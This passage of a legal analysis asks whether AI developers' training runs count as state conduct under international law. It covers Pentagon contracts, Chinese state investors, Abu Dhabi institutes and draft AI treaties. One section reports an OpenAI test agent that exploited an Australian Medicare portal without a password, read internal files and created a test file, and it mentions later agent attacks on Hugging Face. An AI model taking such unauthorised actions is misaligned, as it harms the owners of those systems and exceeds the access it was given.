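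A tribunal also cannot infer control of the other developers from the fact that they signed. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but those suppliers may simply have wanted the business. A clause that the Pentagon puts in every AI contract is a condition of purchase, even if few companies feel able to refuse it. The treatment of Anthropic may have served as a warning to its competitors, but a claimant would need more specific evidence to show direction, such as messages in which OpenAI's managers objected to a demand about a model and then gave in to a threat.

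### Pressure on the release of models

The government can also influence developers by reviewing their models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine frontier models before public release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. Such a review doesn't make the model's training or release an act of the state, because the developer chooses whether to take part and how to respond to the findings. Even a compulsory review would normally be regulation if officials applied the same standards to every developer.

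Officials come closer to direction when they tell one developer what to do with a particular model. They might ask the developer to withhold the model from the public, or to release it first to approved users under official supervision. If the developer was free to refuse and agreed with the officials' concerns, this would be persuasion. If officials gave an order and oversaw how the developer carried it out, the restricted release could be attributable to the state under Article 8.

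This would not make the training attributable to the state, because deciding who may use a finished model does not determine how much computing power was used to train it. Holding back a model is also unlikely to break a treaty that caps training. The state would be more likely to be responsible if it ordered a company to release a dangerous model over the company's objections and the treaty prohibited such releases.

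The release of Mythos in April 2026 looks more like consultation, because Anthropic approached the government about a model that already existed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had briefed senior officials from several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access. It later gave government partners access, and Amodei discussed further cooperation with White House officials. The court mentioned no government order to train Mythos or to limit its release.

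### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should test the system, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the results.

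Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, notes that the text uses "should" throughout.

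The accord is therefore weaker than regulation, and even regulation doesn't make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The accord concerns how companies check their models and leaves them to decide what to train. It also describes the measures as the companies' own commitments. The president's signature is an act of the United States, but it doesn't turn the companies' later conduct into state conduct.

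The government has since become more involved in carrying out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies accepted target dates at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by that same date.

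These dates make the promises more specific, but they are still promises about supervision. For attribution, it would matter whether officials used such meetings to choose a company's next model or decide when a training run should continue. Nothing in the White House's account of the meeting suggests that they did.

Congress could also change the legal position. The accord, as quoted by AI Central, suggests that over time it "may make sense to codify" the measures into law. If a statute gave outside auditors the power to halt a training run, Article 5 could cover the auditors' orders, as it would for the developer appointed to inspect its competitors, but not the training itself.

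The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems. It is consistent with the companies being private businesses subject to the law, but it proves little by itself, because a government can also investigate companies it owns.

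### The result under each test

None of the four companies is an organ of the United States. They are private businesses under American law, and Anthropic's refusal makes it very hard to argue that the company is completely dependent on the state. There is no such refusal to cite for the other three, but a claimant would have to prove complete dependence, and a defence contract worth at most $200 million over two years doesn't prove it. The result would change if Congress placed a developer inside a government department, or if internal records showed that officials decided what it did across all its work.

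Under Article 5, the case for attribution is strongest for a few services to the military. Google's briefings on adversaries might count as intelligence analysis, and OpenAI's engineers might help to operate military systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told The Intercept that AI companies were taking over decisions about risk that should be made democratically. That would be a real transfer of public power if the Pentagon had to follow the companies' risk assessments, but under the published terms the companies only give forecasts and advice. If a law or contract gave a company authority over other people, its use of that authority would be attributable to the United States under Article 5, but its training of AI models still would not.

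The effective control test is also not met, because the public record doesn't show officials controlling any particular training run. Models made for the government, such as Claude Gov, are the most likely to meet it, because officials are more likely to have specified what they wanted. Evidence that officials ordered the training of such a model and controlled the run until it ended could change the result for that model.

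Of the four tests, overall control is the closest to being met, although a court would probably not apply it. The Pentagon gives the companies money, test data and briefings, which could count as support. But the published terms provide for little more than an exchange of information and give officials no part in planning or supervising model development. If the redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract gave the Pentagon that role, OpenAI's training could meet the test even though Anthropic's did not.

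## Would the answer differ for developers in China, the Gulf and Europe?

The rules of attribution are the same for every state, but governments have different ties to their developers. In China, state investors hold small stakes in private developers, and a law obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services. In Abu Dhabi, a government institute trains its own models. France buys from a private company, much as the Pentagon does. Most of these developers' training runs would probably still count as their own conduct rather than the state's, though the Abu Dhabi institute is the most likely exception.

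### DeepSeek, Moonshot and their investors

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, began as a project of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It first took outside money in June 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) had written that this money "came from the Chinese government" and named a state semiconductor fund as the lead investor. In July, Fortune (2026) still named High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner.

Later reports contradicted this. The largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan (Jiang and Chen, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*). TrendForce (2026) reported that a different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, contributed 1 billion yuan. That would buy about 0.25 per cent of the company at its valuation of about 400 billion yuan.

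The state fund did get better terms than the other outside investors. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and with a five-year lock-up, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). The state fund invested directly and kept its vote. In *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, Reuters reported that it could not immediately verify these details, which come from the technology news site The Information. If they are right, the fund can vote but has far too few votes to decide anything. A veto over DeepSeek's budget or its choice of models would matter much more.

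State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round in October, up from 2% in the first, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The state investors included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the vehicle for all the new investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. If ownership followed contributions, state investors from both rounds would together hold about 5% of the company.

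Iran's government bodies controlled just over half of Pak Dairy, and the tribunal still looked for evidence about the dividend decision. A claimant against China would have a much smaller state shareholding to point to. It would also have to show that the state investors voted together on the government's orders, and connect those orders to a particular training run.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is also privately held. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of running large campaigns to "distil" American models, which means training a model on another model's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

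A state's awareness of a company's conduct is not enough to attribute that conduct to the state under Article 8. The agencies may have kept stronger evidence secret, but on the evidence they published, the campaigns would be the companies' own conduct even if every factual accusation were true.

### The duty to help Chinese intelligence

Many people who think that Chinese companies act for the state point to the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). In an English translation, Article 7 requires organisations and citizens, within the limits of the law, to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" and to keep secret whatever they learn about it.

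Article 14 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017) lets the intelligence agencies call on organisations and citizens for necessary help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* translates the verb, *yaoqiu*, as "request", but it can also mean "require", which fits better with the penalties in Article 28. Anyone who unlawfully obstructs intelligence work risks a warning, up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution. Article 28 doesn't specify whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction, so few managers would want to risk it.

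Until an agency invokes the duty in Article 7, it is not an instruction under Article 8 of the ILC Articles. An instruction must relate to particular conduct, and the statute doesn't specify any. The duty applies to a bakery as much as to an AI developer. If the duty were a standing instruction, almost anything anyone in China did to help the intelligence services would count as the state's act, even if no official had asked for it.

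A company under a legal duty may volunteer its help without a separate order, because it already knows what the state expects. But it would still have to decide what to offer, and the International Court of Justice did not treat Khomeini's general call to action as an instruction to seize an embassy. The duty also concerns intelligence work, and although the statute defines this broadly, training a chatbot to sell to the public is hard to fit within it.

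The position changes once an agency uses its powers. If it required DeepSeek to hand over certain users' conversations, the demand would be an instruction, and handing over the data would be attributable to China. If the agency required DeepSeek to train a model to sort intercepted messages, that training run would also be attributable to China, but DeepSeek's work on its next commercial model would not be.

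Article 12 may be even more useful to a claimant. It lets the agencies set up cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them. Entrusting a task to a company is close to instructing it, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the task was governmental, such as gathering intelligence, Article 5 of the ILC Articles might also apply, because a statute would have authorised the delegation. A mere duty to assist isn't enough for Article 5 to apply, because it gives the company no power over anyone else.

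China's National Intelligence Law was last amended in 2018, according to a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026).

### The claim that Chinese companies are arms of the state

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute, contrasted American companies, which may resist defence work or set conditions, with Chinese companies, which she argues are unlikely to do so and "in law, unable to". On this view, asking for proof of a state order misses how the Chinese system works, because a company that can't refuse will do what the state wants without an order.

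Good evidence shows that the Chinese state can influence developers in many ways. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls this "state steering" and lists tools including security reviews, compulsory registration of models, public procurement, access to computing power and informal guidance from officials. The article concludes that Beijing can make a private laboratory work like a national asset without taking it over.

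Some of these tools apply to specific company decisions. China forced the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI models and services. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster then announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures to release their models and authorise their use abroad (The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026). The Manus order was plainly an act of the state. The approvals look more like licences, which leave the company to decide whether to go ahead.

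Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company the Party organisation is supposed to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

A Party organisation therefore gives officials a way to pass on instructions, but its existence doesn't prove that they have used it. If a Party secretary ordered a training run, China might argue that the Party is not formally part of the state. That argument would probably fail if the secretary also held public office or was passing on a government decision, because formal titles are not decisive under Article 4. The argument would be stronger if the order came from an employee who ran the Party branch in the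 company's office.

The other main argument for attribution rests on *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of "Chinese Military Companies" (Holland & Knight, 2026), including Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models. The list determines whom the Pentagon may buy from, but it doesn't establish that China's army controlled any training run at either company.

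In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The accusation came from a rival government and is hard to check, but it is some evidence. The Cairo Review therefore went too far when it found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories had been deeply involved in the country's military industry, in contrast to the American companies. Even if the accusation is accurate, willingly supporting a state is different from acting under its control. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's and Google's work for the Pentagon.

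The best reply to the wider claim is that a state can influence a company without controlling what it did on a particular occasion. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to innovation at private companies, though it also credits state support. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would put research ahead of short-term profit, and he arranged the first funding round to keep control himself. This suggests he makes real decisions, so DeepSeek is probably not completely dependent on the state.

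Even the US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies describes the company as privately owned, though it warns that Chinese law gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Such access is a sensible reason not to give DeepSeek government data, but it isn't a reason to attribute DeepSeek's training runs to China.

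The legal test for attribution is whether the government made the demand. The same test applies to a Chinese company, although Rostoum is right that such a company would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse its government in public.

### Zhipu and the public institutes

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has closer ties to public bodies. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and in 2025 it raised money from investment funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in 2026 (The Straits Times, *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*).

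Cities are part of the state, so a claimant could add their holdings together. The claimant would still have to prove that the cities acted together, and each may have invested only because it wanted Zhipu to open an office there. Zhipu's stock exchange listing also makes it harder to treat the company as a mere instrument of the state, because its directors must answer to private shareholders. The listing helps a claimant mainly by requiring Zhipu to disclose its large shareholders' stakes and some of its dealings with them.

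The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are harder cases. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed the academy's creation in 2018 as a non-profit research body. The Shanghai laboratory was created in 2020 with Shanghai's support. RAND describes such institutes as part of local industrial policy.

A research institute isn't a state organ just because the state founded and funds it. If Chinese law places the institute within the government's own structure, Article 4 applies and all its official research is China's conduct. Otherwise a claimant would need to know who appoints the director, who approves the research plan and whether the institute can turn down a government project. China's public institutions also include universities and hospitals, so even formal public status might not settle whether an institute is a state organ.

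Attribution under Article 8 could be easier to prove for a single project. If the Shanghai government commissioned a model, set its size and decided at each stage whether training should continue, the training run would be attributable to China whether or not the laboratory was a state organ.

### Abu Dhabi's institute and its technology group

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which trains the Falcon models, is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the federation is responsible under international law for what the emirates' organs do.

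If Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council is part of the emirate's government, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of the council, then TII's training of a Falcon model is an act of the UAE. It wouldn't matter that TII publishes many of its models for anyone to use, or that companies build products on them. The UAE could reply that TII is a separate legal person with its own managers and scientists. Separate legal personality would not be enough by itself, but the argument might succeed if TII chose its own research in practice.

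G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company that helped develop the Arabic-language model Jais. In 2025 its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on the board.

The chairman's two roles make G42 difficult to classify. If he approves a training run at a board meeting, he could be acting as the head of a business or as a senior official. His membership of the ruling family doesn't make every business decision he takes an act of the state. A tribunal would probably look at the reasons in the minutes, whether government staff had prepared the decision and whether the other directors had a real choice. In *Bayindir*, the approval of Pakistan's military ruler was enough for attribution, but he had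 expressly cleared the decision in dispute.

G42 also depends on the United States, because it needs American chips for its largest projects. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The US government can therefore slow G42's training by withholding chips, but this does not make the training an act of the United States, just as the chairman's position alone does not make it an act of the UAE.

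### Mistral and the French armed forces

Of these developers, Mistral, a private company in Paris, most resembles the American ones. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry intended to run them on French infrastructure. The French state investment bank Bpifrance is an investor in Mistral, but a smaller one than the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11% of the company in September 2025.

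As with the American companies, the forces' use of the models is the state's conduct, but the sale of access is not. If, under the agreement, ministry officials also supplied classified data, specified what an adapted model should do and controlled the work from start to finish, the adaptation would probably be France's conduct under Article 8, but the earlier training of the general model would not.

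Mistral hasn't had a public confrontation with its government like the one Anthropic had, so there is less evidence of how independent it would be under pressure. But the claimant has to prove dependence, and a company with foreign investors and many private customers is unlikely to be an instrument of the French state.

### The likely results

The table covers the training of general-purpose models. The confidence level applies to the whole result and is lower where that result depends on founding documents or internal decisions that a claimant would still have to obtain.

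| Developer | Legal form | Documented state tie | Article 4: organ or complete dependence | Article 5: governmental authority | Article 8: instructions, direction or control | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private company | State investors with roughly 5%; one has direct voting rights | No | No | No, unless officials ordered a run | Medium to high |
| Moonshot | Private company | US allegation that the state knew of its distillation | No | No | No, unless officials ordered a run | Medium |
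| Zhipu | Listed company | Investment by city governments | Probably no | No | Probably no | Medium |
| Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Publicly backed research institutes | Founding support from city governments | Uncertain; depends on their status and independence | Probably no | Possible for a commissioned model | Low |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Government research institute | Part of an Abu Dhabi government council | Probably yes | Not needed if it is an organ | Not needed if it is an organ | Medium |
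| G42 | Company | Chairman was also national security adviser; sovereign fund investment | Probably no | No | Uncertain; depends on how decisions were made | Low to medium |
| Mistral | Private company | Framework agreement with the armed forces | No | No | No, except perhaps for a military version | High |

### Whether the tests favour informal government

On paper, the tests apply in the same way to every political system, and a tribunal would not have to decide whether a country is a democracy to use them. Article 4 can cover a body that is part of the state in practice but not in law, and an instruction under Article 8 can be a phone call or a signed order.

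The difference lies in the evidence. If the Pentagon wants a company to change a model, the evidence may include a contract, a formal threat and a court record. A Chinese official might get the same result in a private meeting, and anyone who describes an intelligence request risks punishment for revealing secrets. In Abu Dhabi, the official and the company's chairman may be the same person. Even if all three governments exerted the same influence, a foreign state would find the American case easiest to prove, and to that extent the tests favour governments that rely on informal methods.

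The attribution rules also leave out influence that works without any contact between officials and the company. Suppose two developers each train a model their government wants, one because a minister ordered it and the other because its managers feared what would happen if they didn't. Only the first has acted on an instruction. Mačák's account of direction, a continuing relationship that may rest on threats, would cover some cases of the second kind, but not a company that had no contact with officials and guessed what they wanted. This limit is reasonable, since a state would otherwise be responsible for its companies' mistaken guesses, but it benefits governments whose companies are afraid to displease them.

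Governments would disagree about which countries' companies should be presumed to act for the state. According to The Cairo Review, some American analysts already regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic and to the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency. Like China, the United States can require companies to assist the state. Rostoum notes that American law can compel telecoms companies to help with foreign surveillance. A tribunal that treated the Chinese statute as proof of state control would have to explain why the American one was different.

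A better solution is to be more flexible about proof. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which concerned mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may rely more freely on inference when another state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lies. It still required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. For a training run, a claimant might show that a developer cancelled its own plans after meeting officials, received computing power from the state the same week and began a model for which it had no customers. That evidence could support an inference that officials had ordered the run, whether the developer was in Hangzhou or California.

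## When must a state answer for a developer it does not control?

A state may be responsible for failing to prevent a training run even if a claimant can't prove that officials ordered or controlled it. A state can also make a private act its own by adopting it afterwards. The International Court of Justice found both kinds of responsibility in the case over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

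### The two phases of the Tehran hostages case

The International Court of Justice divided the events in *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980) into two phases. In the first, on 4 November 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran in about three hours and took its staff hostage. The militants had no official status, and the evidence did not show that any state body had charged them with the operation, so the attack itself was not Iran's act.

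Iran had still broken its own duty under the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy. No police officer, soldier or official intervened, although the embassy repeatedly called for help.

Iran's failure to protect the embassy in November 1979 was hard to excuse because it had protected the embassy before. When armed attackers seized the building that February, Revolutionary Guards arrived promptly and freed the ambassador. Police also protected it from a large crowd three days before the November attack. The International Court of Justice concluded that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations and knew they had to act urgently, had the means to act and completely failed to do so.

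The second phase began once the militants held the building. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly approved the occupation on 5 November. On 17 November he decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The court held that this approval and the decision to continue the occupation made the occupation an act of Iran and the militants Iran's agents. From then on, Iran was responsible for the detention itself as well as for failing to end it.

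Khomeini reportedly telephoned the militants on the evening of the attack to congratulate them, but the judges held that this did not change the attack's originally private character.

### Adopting a developer's conduct

The International Law Commission drew on this judgment for Article 11, which attributes private conduct to a state that both acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. A state does not adopt conduct merely by admitting that it took place or by praising it. But it need not make a formal declaration, because a tribunal can infer adoption from the state's actions. A state can also adopt only part of the conduct.

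The Commission also sees good reason to hold a state responsible for an act from the time it began, if the state later adopts the act clearly and without qualification. Whether adoption applied retroactively made no difference in the Tehran case, because Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy.

Suppose an AI company steals a competitor's model from another country. If the company's government only congratulates the engineers, the theft remains the company's act. But if the government announces that it will keep the model until the other country lifts its export controls, and orders the company to hold on to it, the case looks much more like the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

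A ministry that buys access to a model trained above the cap acquires a product but does not accept the training as its own act. A government could, however, deliberately accept the training as its own in the hope of bringing the model within an exemption.

### What due diligence requires

Iran's failure to protect the embassy was a failure of due diligence. Due diligence is a standard of care and doesn't create a duty by itself. Another rule must require the state to prevent the harm, as the Vienna Conventions did for the embassy.

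In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated regulating private emitters as part of a state's customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent the harm, not simply because the harm occurs. A tribunal has to judge whether the state did enough on the facts of each case.

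The standard rises with the risk. The court called it "stringent" for climate change because the harm could be serious and irreversible. It said that the measures necessary under the law of the sea may include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. States must also assess planned activities if they have reasonable grounds to expect substantial marine pollution.

A government can also breach its duty by supporting an industry. The International Court of Justice's examples included licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government that licensed or subsidised a dangerous training run might have to defend that decision, even though the run remained the company's act.

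No such duty clearly exists for AI training. The climate opinion relied on environmental treaties and on a customary rule about environmental harm, and neither mentions AI models. A claimant would probably rely instead on the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

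The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle to holding a state responsible. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the court went a little further, holding that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. That standard would stop a government from escaping responsibility by refusing to look at obvious evidence, but it doesn't require the government to monitor every computer in the country.

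States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In a statement published by the UN in 2021, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal duty that would make it a general obligation. The US government would probably repeat that argument if another country complained about an AI agent.

Even a successful claim that a state failed to prevent harm may also bring less compensation than a claim based on attribution. The International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented it. A state that complained of another state's poor AI regulation would face the same difficulty if the developer might have caused the harm even under proper regulation.

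### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how these rules would work for AI. OpenAI had asked an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. This was part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events, largely from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password.

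The agent read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The incident happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in California, and this is probably why some reports give the earlier date. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

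#### Whether the intrusion was an act of the United States

On the public evidence, the intrusion was not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and looking up statistics for an internal test involves no public power. Nothing published suggests that American officials asked for the test or controlled how OpenAI ran it. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon concern other work, so they don't show either. The published accounts also don't mention any American official adopting the intrusion as an act of the United States.

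OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but that is not why attribution fails. The same test run by a US government laboratory would have been the state's conduct, whatever the staff intended.

#### What the United States would have had to know

Without attribution, Australia would need to identify a failure by the United States itself. That would be difficult, because American officials could hardly have stopped an intrusion in June that OpenAI had apparently not noticed. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, following a review of what the company called "billions" of agent runs.

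A claim about the following weeks would be more plausible. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania was responsible because it knew about the minefield and failed to warn approaching ships. The flaw in the Medicare portal also remained a danger after the agent had left. OpenAI reported the flaw to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

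A warning in August would therefore have been useful. But Australia would have to prove that American officials knew about the flaw by then, and the published timeline doesn't show whether or when they found out. The evidence of delay is much stronger against OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, admitted that it should have told those affected much sooner and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

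#### What the United States would have had to do

Australia could argue instead that the United States should have regulated OpenAI better before June. It might say that a careful government would have required developers to keep unsafeguarded agents off the open internet, monitor their tests and report intrusions quickly. For this argument, American officials need not have known about the particular test, but they must have had reason to expect one like it.

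Public warning signs were weaker in June than they are now. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If an American AI agent broke into another foreign system now, the United States would find it much harder to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

Australia's own rules would also weaken its claim about June. Its government announced plans only in November for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. Australia would find it awkward to argue that any reasonable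 state would already have had such rules in June.

The United States could answer that the agent broke no law even in Australia, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports. The report offers only limited support for that answer, because no court appears to have decided the question. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

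A gap in Australian law also does not settle what the United States should have done. The company is based in the United States, which can inspect it, while Australia can mostly only protect its own websites. If Australia first established that the United States owed it a duty to prevent such intrusions, a tribunal could reasonably expect more of the United States because it has better access to the source of the risk.

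#### Whether Australia could show a breach

Even then, the harm was probably too small to trigger such a duty. The customary duty to prevent environmental damage applies only to significant harm, and lawyers who accept a similar duty in cyberspace usually require serious consequences. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Services Australia rated it low.

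It is also unclear which of Australia's rights the intrusion violated. Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging it breaches the other state's sovereignty, and international law has no general ban on espionage. A private agent reading internal file names is one of the milder kinds of intrusion in that dispute.

On the public facts, Australia probably could not show that the United States broke international law. The government has not published its full review of the incident, and the case would be stronger if there were evidence that American officials had known about the flaw and kept quiet, or if the harm had been worse. If an agent had shut down Medicare payments for several days, and American officials had been specifically warned and could have stopped it, the facts would resemble Iran's failure to protect the embassy.

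### Treaties that bind private developers through their states

Australia has difficulties mostly because no treaty spells out what the United States must do about private developers. States have written such duties for other technologies, and those duties apply regardless of who controls the company.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes furthest in making states answer for private conduct. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also need a state's authorisation and continuing supervision. Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI attributes a company's conduct to the state or makes the state guarantee that the company will comply with the treaty. Either way, a state can't defend itself by showing that it did not direct the company, so Article VI works as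 a special rule of the kind allowed by Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

China relied on this provision in a note to the UN Secretary-General in December 2021. It complained that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink internet satellites operated by the American company SpaceX. China pointed out that states are responsible for what their private companies do in space, so it did not need to show that the US government had chosen the satellites' orbits.

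Article VI leaves some doubt about which state must answer for a private project as its "national activity", and an AI treaty that copied the rule would have the same problem. A company registered in one country may train a model in a second country on chips it rents from a firm in a third. The treaty would have to specify which of those states must answer for the training run, or make several responsible.

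Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. The state must make such conduct a crime and extend that criminal law to its nationals abroad. If a private chemist secretly makes nerve gas, the act is not automatically the state's, but the state has broken the convention if it never banned such conduct.

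Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted a similar treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under Article IV, each member promises not to conduct a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, even if the earlier run was lawful.

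The reporting duties cover private developers too. A member must report any planned run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it starts, and must report and halt any run it discovers above the permitted limits. Scher and colleagues cite the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting a country's own industry this way.

The draft is less clear about a run that a company hides from the state. "Not permit" suggests a state is at fault only if it knew about the run or failed to take reasonable steps to find it. But Article I also requires each state to "prevent" development towards superintelligence, which could mean any such run puts the state in breach. A tribunal might not read "prevent" so strictly, because in *Bosnian Genocide* the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to make every reasonable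 effort, not to succeed.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same jurisdiction clause and warns that its drafters are not experts in international law. Negotiators could remove the doubt by making each state answer either for every run in its jurisdiction, as states do for private activities in space, or only for its own lack of care. The stricter rule would give governments a strong reason to inspect developers, but some might refuse responsibility for runs they could not realistically have found.

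Either version would make the dispute over the company that is one-fifth state-owned much easier to resolve. If the company counts as the state, the government conducted a forbidden training run, and if it doesn't, the government permitted one, since it knew about the run and could have stopped it. Attribution would change the result only in a narrower case, such as when the company hid the run from a government that had taken every reasonable precaution.

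The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions to the training limits based on the activity, regardless of who owns the developer. The treaty's technical body could approve larger runs for safety testing, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. A government would gain nothing by showing that a company belonged to the state unless negotiators added an exemption for the state's own models. They would need a test for identifying those models only if they added that exemption.

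## Could these tests decide who is exempt?

Negotiators could write the attribution tests into a state-owner exemption, for instance by lifting the training cap for any run that counts as a member state's own conduct under the general law. No AI treaty contains such a clause, and little seems to have been published on one. The arguments below are therefore this report's own, except where they name a court, an organisation or an author.

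### The case for borrowing the tests

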